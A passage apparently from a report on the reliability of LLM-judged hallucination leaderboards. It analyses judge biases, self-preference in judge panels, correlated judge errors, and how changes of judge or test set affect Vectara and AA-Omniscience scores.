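These estimates may be too high. The annotators' agreement averaged only 0.28 by Krippendorff's alpha, the measure also used for FaithBench. If GPT-4o's answers were better in ways not reflected in these noisy ratings, some of the preference measured as bias in the regression would be deserved.

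### Long answers

Judges may take length as a sign of thoroughness, and their preference for longer answers is easy to detect in side-by-side tests. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that three general-purpose judges preferred longer answers by 5.9 to 11.2 percentage points, while a model trained specifically to score answers had no significant preference for length. When Yang and colleagues added a fixed string of harmless padding to answers, their measure of verbosity bias was 0.547 for the weakest judge and about 0.13 for MiniMax's models. Better judges therefore seem less prone to this bias.

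Judges that grade one answer at a time may not be biased toward longer answers. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that judges gave longer answers higher scores, but the association effectively disappeared once they accounted for human ratings, which suggests that judges and people valued the same things in longer answers.

A judge biased toward longer text would favour whichever generation writes more. In Vectara's August 2025 table, PaLM 2 wrote longer summaries than Gemini 2.0 Flash, so this bias would have helped the older model and made the newer one's lead look smaller. Counting whole summaries has the opposite effect and makes that lead look larger.

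### Doubt and confidence

Hedging is a harder case because it can change what an answer claims. A judge might trust a confident tone too much, or it might treat a cautious but definite answer as no answer. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) includes a test for the first error, which pairs a plain correct answer with the false claim that it is "an indisputable fact" that hair and nails grow after death. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a way to isolate the effect of hedging. A judge reads sentences saying that someone believes an event is "likely", "possible" and so on, and estimates the probability that each is true. Because the judge can't check the statements, its estimate should depend only on the hedging word.

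An operator could adapt the second design to find out which hedges its judge counts as abstentions, though neither design measures the effect of hedging on a hallucination rate. How the judge classifies hedges matters because models hedge at very different rates. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes a set of factuality tests from Google, including short questions that models answer from memory. The grader marked 1.4% of Gemini 3 Pro's answers as "not attempted", compared with 45.1% for Claude 4 Sonnet and 31.3% for its successor, Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

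If a judge wrongly graded one in ten of these abstentions as incorrect, the share of all questions counted as wrong would rise by 4.5 points for Claude 4 Sonnet, 3.1 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.1 for Gemini 3 Pro. A judge that treated every hedged answer alike would therefore still distort the comparison. The distortion wouldn't consistently favour newer models, because hedging fell from Claude 4 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet but rose from 1.9% for OpenAI's o3 to 13.3% for GPT-5.

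A summary can be unfaithful because it drops a hedge. If an article says that a drug may reduce pain and the summary says that it does, a judge that is insensitive to hedging words will miss the error. A generation of models that wrote more assertively would then make more of these undetected errors.

### Citations and formatting

A citation can make an answer look supported whether or not the source supports it. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), judges compared pairs of answers with the same content, one of which displayed something like a citation. On questions from HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, GPT-5.5 chose the cited answer 85.8% of the time. A Claude judge did so 50.9% of the time and a DeepSeek judge 47.2%, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the judge. Source labels alone had one of the strongest effects, so extra length wasn't the cause. When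 judges chose the cited answer, they often described it as better supported or easier to verify.

In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, three kinds of damage to an answer's citations reduced four judges' preference for it by 5.9 to 20.1 points. That doesn't show that the judges checked whether the sources supported the claims. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites other work from 2026 in which judges accepted claims that the cited passages did not support. This error matters most for a hallucination score because it lowers the judge's sensitivity.

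Formatting may have a similar effect. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* includes pairs in which a wrong solution to an arithmetic problem is professionally formatted and the correct one is in plain text.

Both effects are unlikely to have much influence on the two main leaderboards, because answers on AA-Omniscience are short and a summary of a single article rarely needs citations. OpenAI's comparison of models on ChatGPT traffic is more susceptible, because those models could browse the web and their answers may link to what they found. If GPT-5 cited pages more often than o3 did, a grader biased toward cited claims would overstate GPT-5's accuracy relative to o3's.

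### Panels of judges

The usual remedy for family preference is to combine judges from several developers. The best-known example is FACTS Grounding, which checks whether a whole answer is supported by the supplied document. In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) averaged the verdicts of Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reported that models rated their own answers 3.23% higher on average than other models' answers, but did not determine how much of this difference was deserved and how much was bias.

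Their published scores allow a rough correction. The table gives the share of answers each judge passed, averaged over the public and private halves of the test, before answers that ignored the request were removed.

| Answers from | Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge | GPT-4o as judge | Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90.0% | 74.6% | 83.6% |
| GPT-4o | 87.4% | 73.8% | 78.3% |
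| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.4% | 73.3% | 85.0% |

The three self-graded scores average 82.9% and the other six average 80.9%. Both averages weight every model and every judge equally, so differences in the models' quality and the judges' leniency cancel. The 2.0-point difference is an estimate of self-preference, with a margin of error of a little over a point. However, it measures self-preference against the other judges' opinions rather than against verified correct answers.

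With three judges, a bonus of 2 points from one of them adds just 0.7 points to a model's average. But only companies with a model on the panel get this bonus, and their other models may get a family bonus too.

Google later cut the panel to two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. The same self-preference would now raise a model's score by a full point, and the panel no longer includes a Claude model. The candidates' prompts stayed the same. *The FACTS Leaderboard* compares the old and new judges with human labels on 320 answers, and its precision and recall figures imply the rates in the last column below. The middle column comes from an earlier check by Jacovi and colleagues on about 400 other answers.

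| Judge | Ungrounded answers caught, earlier check | Ungrounded answers caught, later check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 44% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 68% | 29% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | – | 49% |
| GPT-5 | – | 68% |

All three original judges caught far fewer ungrounded answers in the later check. Each check contained only 60 to 70 such answers, but chance can't explain drops this large. If newer models wrote the later answers, the judges could be less sensitive to newer models' errors, which would make scores hard to compare across generations. But the later answers may have been harder to judge for other reasons, or the judges' prompts may have differed, so the cause is unclear. GPT-5 was more sensitive, but it also wrongly failed 27% of the grounded answers.

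For the short questions in the same set of tests, Google uses Gemini 2.5 Pro as the only judge and averages three verdicts. It first compared this judge with a panel of Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Grok 4, and found the same rankings. That result is plausible for a judge that has a reference answer, although Gemini also supplied a third of the panel's verdicts.

### When judges make the same mistakes

A panel should also be more accurate than its members if their errors are independent. Tamber and colleagues found little benefit from panels when they tested them on FaithBench with FaithJudge's prompt, which includes annotated examples. A majority vote of Qwen2.5-72B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o reached a balanced accuracy of 80.7%. Adding o3-mini to the vote lowered this to 80.2%, although o3-mini alone reached 84.0%.

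The vote of three still beat each of its members, the best of which scored 79.5%. In a second experiment, a vote of o3-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick had higher balanced accuracy than any single member on three of four sets of answers, including FaithBench when benign and questionable summaries counted as hallucinated. Voting probably helps most when the judges are about equally good, because weak judges can outvote a strong one.

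The second experiment gives another estimate of self-preference. Each of the three judges graded 511 answers from each of the three models. On average, they flagged 68.3 of their own answers and 70.5 of another model's, a difference of 0.4 percentage points. Gemini ranked o3-mini above itself, and Llama ranked itself last. The annotated examples may have reduced favouritism, but this estimate is too noisy to distinguish reliably from the 2-point estimate from FACTS Grounding.

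Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far shared errors reduce the value of a panel. Nine judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, which is close to what a factual-consistency judge does. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

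effective votes = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × φ),

where *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the answer is 2.18. At the same correlation, the original FACTS panel of three would be worth 1.7 votes and the present panel of two 1.4.

The majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable minority readings, because a third of the items were those people disagreed on most. But human annotators counted as 5.8 independent votes on the same measure, so ambiguity alone doesn't explain the result.

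Combining judges from different developers may not reduce shared errors much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.42 between frontier judges from different companies, about the same as the 0.40 between Gemini judges. Frontier and open-weight judges shared fewer errors with each other than judges within either group did. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models have more similar errors. Asking one judge several times helps even less. Yang and colleagues took five votes from Qwen3-1.7B, which raised its accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

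A judge's age may matter as much as its developer when scores are compared across generations. The first FACTS panel contained only models from 2024, and the second only models from 2025. If models from the same period tend to accept the same false claims or miss the same subtle errors, such a panel will favour candidates from its own period, and agreement among its members will make the result look more reliable than it is. Including an older judge or a trained detector might reduce this problem, although *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of judge.

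### Rewriting the same facts in another style

Newer models differ from older ones in both style and content, so comparing their unedited answers can't fully separate the two effects. A controlled test would rewrite an older model's answer in a newer model's style without changing any fact, then have the judge grade both versions. If style doesn't affect the judge, the verdicts should differ no more than they do after a rewrite that keeps the original style. The test should also include newer models' answers rewritten in an older model's style.

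Because the two versions are paired, the test needs fewer answers than a comparison of unrelated ones. If 7% of verdicts change from "hallucinated" to "consistent" in the new style and 3% change the other way, about 490 pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting the imbalance. Changed verdicts can reveal the bias without human labels, but knowing which of the two verdicts was wrong requires them.

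A judge that approved every answer would also pass this test, so some answers should contain a known error. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) validates factuality judges by altering answers in this way. A full design would vary both style and facts. For example, researchers could prepare 500 faithful summaries and 500 with one planted error, and write each in both styles.

| | Older style | Newer style |
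|---|---|---|
| Planted errors flagged | 400 of 500 (80%) | 350 of 500 (70%) |
| Faithful summaries flagged | 25 of 500 (5%) | 15 of 500 (3%) |
| Observed rate if 5% are truly hallucinated | 8.8% | 6.4% |

Style alone would lower the hallucination rate by 2.4 points, of which 1.9 come from fewer false alarms.

Keeping the facts fixed is the difficult part. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) studies how language models distort certainty when they rewrite text, including news about scientific findings and radiology reports. Researchers also disagree about whether changing a hedge changes the facts. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), which rewrites complaints about financial companies, has Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.2 list every factual difference between the two versions, and counts a change in the strength of a claim as a difference. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*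 (2026) instead tells annotators that changing "consistently outperforms" to "arguably outperforms" keeps the same factual claim. A hallucination test should use the stricter rule, because dropping a "may" can itself be a hallucination.

These two studies come closest to the test described here. The first examines decisions about compensation rather than factual accuracy. The second examines factual verdicts on claims that models have rewritten to sound more fluent, academic or impressive, but it doesn't convert one model generation's style into another's. Its method would work on a leaderboard with few changes. The rewriting model should come from a different family than the judge. Otherwise, every rewritten answer would also sound more like the judge, and the test couldn't distinguish a preference for newer writing from the judge's preference for its own.

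## What happens to scores when the judge or the test set is replaced

Comparing two model generations also requires using the same judge and test set for both. Since the two leaderboards began, each operator has replaced its judge at least twice and its test set once.

| Date | Leaderboard | Change |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Vectara | First table: 1,000 short documents, graded by HHEM-1.0 |
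| August 2024 | Vectara | HHEM-2.1 becomes the judge |
| November 2025 | Vectara | More than 7,700 longer articles, a new prompt and a commercial version of HHEM |
| November 2025 | AA-Omniscience | Launch: 6,000 questions, graded by Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| By August 2026 | AA-Omniscience | Gemini 3 Flash Preview has become the judge |
| 6 August 2026 | AA-Omniscience | GPT-5.6 Luna becomes the judge |
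| 27 October 2026 | AA-Omniscience | Version 1.1: 3,000 questions |

### A new judge for AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis (2026) described the switch to GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, as part of a minor update. It picked Luna for its strong agreement with human judgment and updated every published score at the same time. Most models moved by less than a point on the company's overall Intelligence Index. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 rose the most, by 2.7 points, and the same models stayed at the top.

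The scores were all updated together, so those in the current table come from the same judge. Comparing them with a figure printed in 2025 still means comparing Luna's verdicts with Gemini's. Even a shared judge can treat older and newer models differently, and Artificial Analysis gave no figure for Luna's agreement with people, either overall or by model generation.

Small movements in the index are also weak evidence about hallucination rates. The non-hallucination rate has a weight of 5% in the current index, so a 10-point change in a model's hallucination rate would move its index by only half a point. The weights may have been different in August, but any small weight would cause the same problem. The update also changed the judges of two other tests and the version of a third, and some of the effects of these changes may have cancelled out.

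### Removing the questions that newer models get right

For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis removed saturated questions, which the best models nearly always answer correctly, and 600 questions that it had published. It also added new questions and corrected others. It says that the new scores are not directly comparable with the old ones. The company also removed saturated problems from a physics test called CritPt, dropping the 30 that seven frontier models had solved in all five attempts.

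Dropping such questions affects old and new models differently. In the made-up example below, the test starts with 6,000 questions and loses 2,000. The newer model had answered all 2,000 correctly. The older one had answered 1,200 correctly and 700 wrongly, and had abstained on 100.

| | Newer, before | Newer, after | Older, before | Older, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3,600 | 1,600 | 2,400 | 1,200 |
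| Incorrect | 1,440 | 1,440 | 2,160 | 1,460 |
| Abstained | 960 | 960 | 1,440 | 1,340 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 40% | 40% | 30% |
| Hallucination rate | 60% | 60% | 60% | 52% |

The newer model's hallucination rate doesn't change, because it had answered the discarded questions correctly and the rate's denominator excludes correct answers. The older model's rate falls by 8 points, because it had guessed freely on those easier questions. The two rates were equal before, so the older model now looks more cautious, although neither model's behaviour has changed. The newer model's lead in accuracy also halves, because the discarded questions included many that only it could answer.

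Artificial Analysis explains on its page for the new version that most models have lower net scores because the dataset changed, not because the models got worse. Claude Fable 5.1 seems to be an exception. Its accuracy went from 67.2% on the first version to 68% on the second, and its net score rose from about 43 to 46. If both results come from the same settings, the new questions did not lower every model's score by a similar amount.

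Two sets of questions from the same source, graded by the same judge, can give almost the same scores. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions of version 1.1 had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by an average of 0.2 points. Scores become harder to compare when questions are selected by how well current models do on them.

### The same summaries under two Vectara judges

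HHEM-1.0 was limited to 512 tokens, while Vectara's second leaderboard used HHEM-2.1 on texts of up to 4,096 tokens. Vectara illustrates the difference between the two models with a summary of a passage about the film *Boyhood*. The summary names a director and two writers whom the passage never mentions. HHEM-1.0 gave it 0.98, close to a perfect score, and HHEM-2.1 gave it 0.26, which counts as a hallucination.

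Vectara probably graded the same summaries from several models before and after this change, which is close to an experiment on its effect. An early copy of the leaderboard's documentation gives the standings of 1 November 2023, under HHEM-1.0. Those models have exactly the same answer rates and average summary lengths there as in the August 2025 standings.

| Model | Average words, both tables | HHEM-1.0 | HHEM-2.1 |
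|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 81.1 | 3.0% | 1.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 84.1 | 3.5% | 1.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 84.9 | 5.1% | 5.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 119.9 | 5.6% | 11.3% |

The new judge nearly halved the measured hallucination rates of the two OpenAI models and doubled that of Llama 2 7B, the smallest Llama model. Llama 2 7B's rate went from about twice GPT-4's to more than six times GPT-4's, although neither model's summaries had apparently changed.

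Vectara may have changed the set of documents too. Its documentation gives 831 as the number it scored, but TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did* gives more precise rates, such as 0.795% and 1.49%, that don't correspond to whole numbers of summaries out of 831 but do fit 8 and 15 out of 1,006. Extra documents can't explain GPT-4's improvement, however, because adding documents can't reduce the number of flagged summaries, which fell from 25 (3.0% of 831) to 18 (1.8% of 1,006).

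A better judge can widen gaps without being biased. If each judge has the same error rates on every model, the formula for the observed rate implies that

new rate = constant + (*J* of new judge ÷ *J* of old judge) × old rate,

where *J* is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. All the models should then lie on one straight line. The gap between GPT-4 and Llama 2 7B grew from 2.6 points to 9.5, or 3.7 times. Since *J* can't exceed 1, HHEM-1.0's *J* would have been at most 0.27, which means a balanced accuracy of at most 64%. This is a rough figure, because the 2.6-point gap has a margin of error of about 2 points.

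Llama 2 70B doesn't fit that line well. The line predicts a new rate of 9.5% from the model's old one, but the actual rate is 5.9%. Sampling noise or a judge that treated the models unequally could explain the difference, and four models from a single year are too few to tell which. In either case, adding a fixed number of points to the old scores would not have produced the new ones.

### Nine models on both Vectara test sets

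The larger change came in November 2025, when Vectara introduced a new test because the best models had bunched together at the top of the old one. Vectara expected the new test's longer, harder articles to raise hallucination rates. It then retested many models from the old leaderboard. Psychometricians use this kind of overlap to place two sets of scores on one scale, which they call linking.

| Model | Old test | New test | Change in points |
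|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.4% | 15.1% | +13.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.0% | 5.6% | +3.6 |
| Grok-3 | 2.1% | 5.8% | +3.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.9% | 6.1% | +2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4.2% | 11.8% | +7.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 9.8% | +5.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4.6% | 8.2% | +3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.5% | 12.0% | +6.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.3% | 11.3% | −3.0 |

These figures come from a third-party compilation, and not all of them can be confirmed. The August 2025 table copied by Ecosyste.ms has the same rates on the old test for seven of the models, but it predates the two Claude 4.5 models. For the new test, Vectara's launch post confirms only that GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1 were above 10%.

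The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.25 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship). Without GPT-5, which fell from first place to last, it is 0.79. For the seven models with confirmed old rates, the correlation is 0.14, or 0.83 without GPT-5. With only nine models, the 95% confidence interval around 0.25 is wide, from about −0.5 to 0.8, so the data are compatible with anything from a partly reversed order to a largely preserved one.

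The result also depends on which version of each model the labels refer to. GPT-5's old rate was 1.4% at its high reasoning setting and 4.9% at its minimal setting. If the 15.1% came from the minimal setting, the correlation for all nine models would be 0.78 instead of 0.25.

It is also unclear which DeepSeek models the new test used, because Vectara's documentation lists the same address, `deepseek-chat`, for V2.5, V3 and V3-0324. On the old test, V3-0324 had a rate of 8.0%, about twice that of the original V3, and a later release of R1 had a rate of 7.7%, about half that of the original R1. If the new test used both of these later releases, the correlation between old and new rates would be zero.

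The simplest form of linking adds the average change to every old score. The average here is 4.8 points, so a model at 10% on the old test would get about 15% on the new one. This method works badly on these nine models. It predicts 6.2% for GPT-5, which scored 15.1%, and 19.1% for DeepSeek-R1, which scored 11.3%. For a tenth model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whose two rates both come from Vectara, it predicts 7.7%, but the model scored 3.3% on the new test, up from 2.9% on the old one.

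PaLM 2, a 2023 model which had a rate of 14.1% on the old test, would get a linked score of 18.9%. The 95% prediction interval runs from about 8% to 30% because the changes vary so much among the nine models. Adding more models scored on both tests would give a better estimate of the average change but narrow this interval only a little, since most of the uncertainty comes from how much the change differs from model to model.

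The shared models are also a poor sample for comparing generations. Vectara left out models it believed were no longer in broad use, which removed many of the oldest ones. All nine models in the table date from late 2024 or 2025, so even a link that fitted them perfectly might not hold for a model from 2023.

### Three changes at once

GPT-5's rise of 13.7 points has several possible causes. The old documents came mainly from CNN and the Daily Mail, while the new ones include legal texts, medical texts and technical manuals. The old prompt asked for a summary "covering the core pieces of information described". The new one limits the summary's length and forbids inference and outside knowledge.

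The judge may have changed as well. Vectara used the commercial HHEM-2.1 in August 2025, and its November launch post mentions only a "commercial strength" HHEM. By May 2026, DEV.co's page on the leaderboard listed HHEM-2.3 as the judge. If the newer version is better at catching added facts, it would raise the reported hallucination rates of models that add many of them.

Harder articles can't fully explain the change, because they should have raised every model's rate, but DeepSeek-R1's fell. The explicit ban on outside knowledge may have stopped R1 from adding facts such as "South Korean", or the new test may have used a later release of R1. The two tables provide no evidence for one explanation over the other.

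The articles, the prompt and the judge each have an old and a new version, which makes eight possible combinations. Vectara has published rates for only two of them, all old and all new. These two rates can't show how much of the 13.7-point difference each change caused.

Knowing more of the combinations might still not give each cause a fixed share. Suppose a model has these rates with the prompt held constant:

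| | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Old articles | 2% | 4% |
| New articles | 5% | 12% |

The total rise is 10 points. The new judge adds 2 points on the old articles and 7 on the new ones, perhaps because long articles produce errors that only the new judge detects. The amount of the rise due to the judge therefore depends on which articles are used to measure it. An operator can still report all four rates, one for each judge on each set of articles, so that readers can see that the judge matters more on long articles.

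### Studies in which only the judge changes

Controlled studies avoid this problem by giving several judges the same texts. Yang and colleagues (July 2026) use the term "evaluator-replacement ambiguity" for cases where a score changes after the judge is replaced and nobody can tell why. They tested four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 as judges on answers that people had already judged. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky comparisons, the smallest Qwen3 model was 46.3% accurate and the next size up was 61.7% accurate.

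Most other upgrades made little difference. Of 18 comparisons between neighbouring sizes or releases, only two showed a statistically significant gain, both for that same step. On a set of 200 technical answers that the judges graded one at a time, as a hallucination judge would, the largest Qwen3 model matched the human labels less often than the smallest (53.0% against 59.5%), though the difference could be chance. So a newer or larger judge is not necessarily better for a particular test.

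Two equally accurate judges aren't necessarily interchangeable. If each is right on 70% of yes/no verdicts, they could make exactly the same mistakes or disagree on as many as 60% of the answers. The significance test that Yang and colleagues used compares how often only the first judge is right with how often only the second is. If these numbers are equal, the test finds no difference, however large both are. But if one judge makes its mistakes mainly on older models' answers and the other on newer models' answers, switching judges would change the ranking.

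*MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence closer to hallucination scores, because this benchmark for the German public sector includes a measure of faithfulness to a source text. GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 3 each graded the same 200 answers per measure. The researchers also had GPT-4o mini repeat its grading ten times to see how much a single judge varies.

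Scores for the same answer varied 2 to 4 times as much between judges as between repeated runs of GPT-4o mini, depending on the measure. For faithfulness, the standard deviation was 0.100 between judges and 0.043 between runs. An operator who only repeats the grading with one judge, the cheapest check available, would therefore miss most of the variation that changing the judge can cause.

Mistral Large 3 gave the answers an average faithfulness of 0.898, compared with 0.823 from GPT-4o mini. If the remainder is read as unsupported content, switching from Mistral to GPT-4o mini would raise the unsupported share of the same answers from 10.2% to 17.7%, an increase of about 70%. GPT-4o mini was the strictest judge on 90% of the faithfulness samples. It counted a causal link as supported only if the source stated it explicitly, while Llama accepted one that followed from the meaning of the text.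 Whether a summary that makes a sound inference counts as hallucinated depends on the same distinction.

The judges ranked the answers differently, so correcting for a consistently strict judge would not be enough to make their scores comparable. Their average rank correlation for faithfulness was 0.55, and their agreement on the scores themselves was about as low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.51. Agreement was highest, at 0.68, when the judges checked the factual correctness of answers to questions, while the same measure was only 0.55 for summaries. Dalerci and colleagues suggest that short, constrained answers are easier to verify. That makes a change of judge less worrying for AA-Omniscience than for a summarisation test.

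Dalerci and colleagues also varied the prompt and the test set separately. When they gave 15 models three versions of a summarisation prompt, the rankings correlated at an average of 0.68 by Kendall's tau, a stricter measure than the usual rank correlation, and one model moved by as many as seven places. In another test, they ranked 39 models on public datasets alone and then with their own datasets added. The rank correlation was 0.91 for summarisation and 0.88 for question answering, but both rankings included the public data, which makes them more alike. Even so, 31% of the models moved at least five places in summarisation and 41% in question answering.

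*Same Text, Different Numbers* (Boustanifar and Mansouri, 2026) is the largest of these comparisons, though it isn't about hallucination. Seven models from different developers read the question-and-answer sessions of 1,946 company earnings calls and scored them on 13 measures, such as sentiment and political risk. The average rank correlation between two models was 0.52. It was highest for sentiment (0.85) and lowest for the share of words that give specific information, such as names and dates (0.23), even though that measure had an explicit counting rule. A precise written rule therefore doesn't guarantee that two judges will apply it the same way.

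Their breakdown of the variation shows how much linking could remove. On average, 34% came from differences between calls that all the judges recognised, 33% from some judges scoring higher than others overall, and 32% from judges reacting differently to particular calls. Linking can remove the second part by subtracting each judge's average, but it can't remove the third. The judges' shared view of the calls then makes up only about half of the remaining variation (34 ÷ 66).

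A leaderboard averages thousands of verdicts for each model, so disagreements between two judges about particular summaries mostly cancel out in the hallucination rate if they are unrelated to which model wrote the summary. They don't cancel out if they stem from a trait that one generation of models shares, such as a habit of inferring causes. None of these three studies measured how much of the disagreement stems from such traits. Measuring it requires comparing the judges separately on older and newer models' answers.

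### Keeping old and new scores on one scale

An operator can make that comparison if it has kept each model's full output, the exact model version and settings, the prompt and the article. Yang and colleagues add that reports should state how many of the judge's verdicts the software could read and what it did with the others. If the software counted every unreadable verdict as a pass, a judge that made more formatting errors would appear to find fewer hallucinations.

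Before retiring the old judge, the operator can have both judges grade all the stored answers. The table below uses made-up data for 1,000 answers from each of two models.

| | Both judges flag | Only old judge flags | Only new judge flags | Old rate | New rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 80 | 20 | 40 | 10% | 12% |
| Newer model | 30 | 20 | 70 | 5% | 10% |

The newer model's lead shrinks from 5 points to 2. The change of judge must be the cause, since nothing else changed. Human reviewers could find out which judge is more accurate by checking the 150 answers on which the judges disagree, plus a sample of the rest. If most of the 70 answers that only the new judge flagged contain errors, the old judge overrated the newer model, but if most are sound, the new judge underrates it.

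Regrading with a small detector is quick. Vectara reports that HHEM-2.1 takes 0.6 seconds to grade a 4,096-token text on a consumer graphics card. At that speed, regrading 1,000 summaries from each of 150 models would take about 25 hours on one card. Models that their developers have withdrawn can also be regraded if someone saved their summaries, so today's judge could still score PaLM 2 on the old articles.

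The old judge has to remain available as well. An operator can keep a downloadable detector indefinitely, but loses access to another company's hosted model when that company retires it. A hosted judge might also change under the same name. When Vectara tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 as judges on RAGTruth, their precision and recall were nearly the reverse of those in an earlier paper that had used the same prompt. Vectara, which sells a competing kind of judge, suspects that OpenAI had updated the models in between, but this is only a hypothesis. Recording the judge's exact version and regrading a fixed set of answers every month would guard against unnoticed changes.

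Regrading old answers can't make scores comparable after the articles or prompt change, because the models have to write new answers. The operator can instead keep some of the old items in the new test and report scores on them separately. AA-Omniscience may already allow this, since version 1.1 probably retains many of the original questions unchanged. Scores on those questions from the same judge would be comparable across versions, but they would cover only the harder part of the original test because the saturated questions are gone.

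Vectara's new collection has a rough equivalent. Vectara already breaks down its results by article length and subject, so it could publish rates for short news articles alone, which resemble the old test. If GPT-5's rate on those were close to 1.4%, the longer and more technical articles would be the likely reason its overall rate rose. If it were closer to 15%, the prompt or the judge would be the more likely reason.

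Common models are still useful for checking the link, provided that they cover several generations and developers, include both terse and wordy models, and run at the same version and settings each time. One model isn't enough, because any two sets of scores can be made to agree on a single model. For example, Artificial Analysis fixes the scale of GDPval-AA, a test of office work scored by comparing pairs of submissions, by always giving DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1,600 points, which only keeps the scores from drifting as a whole. Checking whether old and new scores lie on a straight line takes at least three models, and telling a real departure from noise takes many more.

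An operator should also test the link on models that weren't used to build it. Leaving out each of the nine Vectara models in turn and predicting its new rate from a link fitted to the other eight gives an average error of about 3.5 points. Ignoring the old scores and guessing the average new rate of the other eight gives a slightly smaller average error, about 3.1 points.

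## How far published leaderboard trends can be trusted

On Vectara's leaderboard, GPT-4 had a hallucination rate of 3.0% in November 2023, and by August 2025 Gemini 2.0 Flash had a rate of 0.7%. Together, the two figures suggest that leading models cut their hallucination rate by about three quarters in under two years.

This comparison violates the third premise because Vectara had replaced its judge in the meantime. When the newer judge, HHEM-2.1, scores both models, the rate falls from 1.8% for GPT-4 to 0.7%, so a little over half of the apparent improvement came from the change of judge.

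### Gaps of about one point

The remaining gap of 1.1 points is barely larger than sampling noise. For two models that each summarise 1,000 articles, the 95% margin of error on the gap between their rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, is

1.96 × √[(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) ÷ 1,000].

The table applies this to rates from the August 2025 standings copied by Ecosyste.ms.

| Models | Rates | Gap in points | Margin of error |
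|---|---|---|---|
| Finix-S1-32B and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.6% and 0.7% | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5 (high) | 0.7% and 1.4% | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| GPT-5 (high) and GPT-4 | 1.4% and 1.8% | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4 | 0.7% and 1.8% | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.7% and 4.2% | 3.5 | 1.3 |

Only the last gap is clearly more than noise. For Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4, an exact test, which suits small counts better, gives a p-value of about 0.04 if Vectara scored 1,000 documents and about 0.08 if it scored 831, the number in its documentation. Both models summarised the same articles, so comparing them article by article could show whether the difference is more than noise. For example, if GPT-4's 15 flagged articles included all 6 of Gemini's, the p-value would be 0.004.

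The August 2025 table shows the clustering at the top that led Vectara to replace this test. Twenty-five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-5, have hallucination rates below 2%, with a standard deviation of 0.41 percentage points. If all 25 had the same true rate of 1.4%, testing each on a separate random sample of 1,000 articles would produce a standard deviation of about 0.37 points. The order within this group is therefore probably mostly luck, although this is only a rough check because choosing models with low rates limits their spread and all the models were tested on the same articles.

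Luck also affects which model someone picks to represent 2025. If 25 models all had a true rate of 1.4%, the lowest measured rate would typically be about 0.7%. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the second-lowest rate in the table, so its true rate is probably somewhat higher than 0.7%.

The fall from 3.0% to 0.7% is therefore not a usable trend, and the restated fall from 1.8% to 0.7% is weak evidence of one. Vectara's current test has over 7,700 articles, which reduces the margin of error on the difference between two models scoring near 1% from 0.9 points to 0.3.

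### The same table, developer by developer

GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash also come from different companies. Comparing each company's models with its own earlier ones is more informative, and the August 2025 table allows this with one judge and one set of documents.

| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4: 1.8% | GPT-4o: 1.5% | GPT-5 (high): 1.4% |
| Google | PaLM 2: 14.1% | Gemini 1.5 Pro: 9.1% | Gemini 2.5 Pro (June): 2.6% |
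| Anthropic | Claude 2: 17.4% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 4.6% | Claude Opus 4.1: 4.2% |
| Meta | Llama 2 70B: 5.9% | Llama 3.1 70B: 5.0% | Llama 4 Maverick: 4.6% |
| xAI | Grok: 4.6% | Grok-2: 1.9% | Grok 4: 4.8% |

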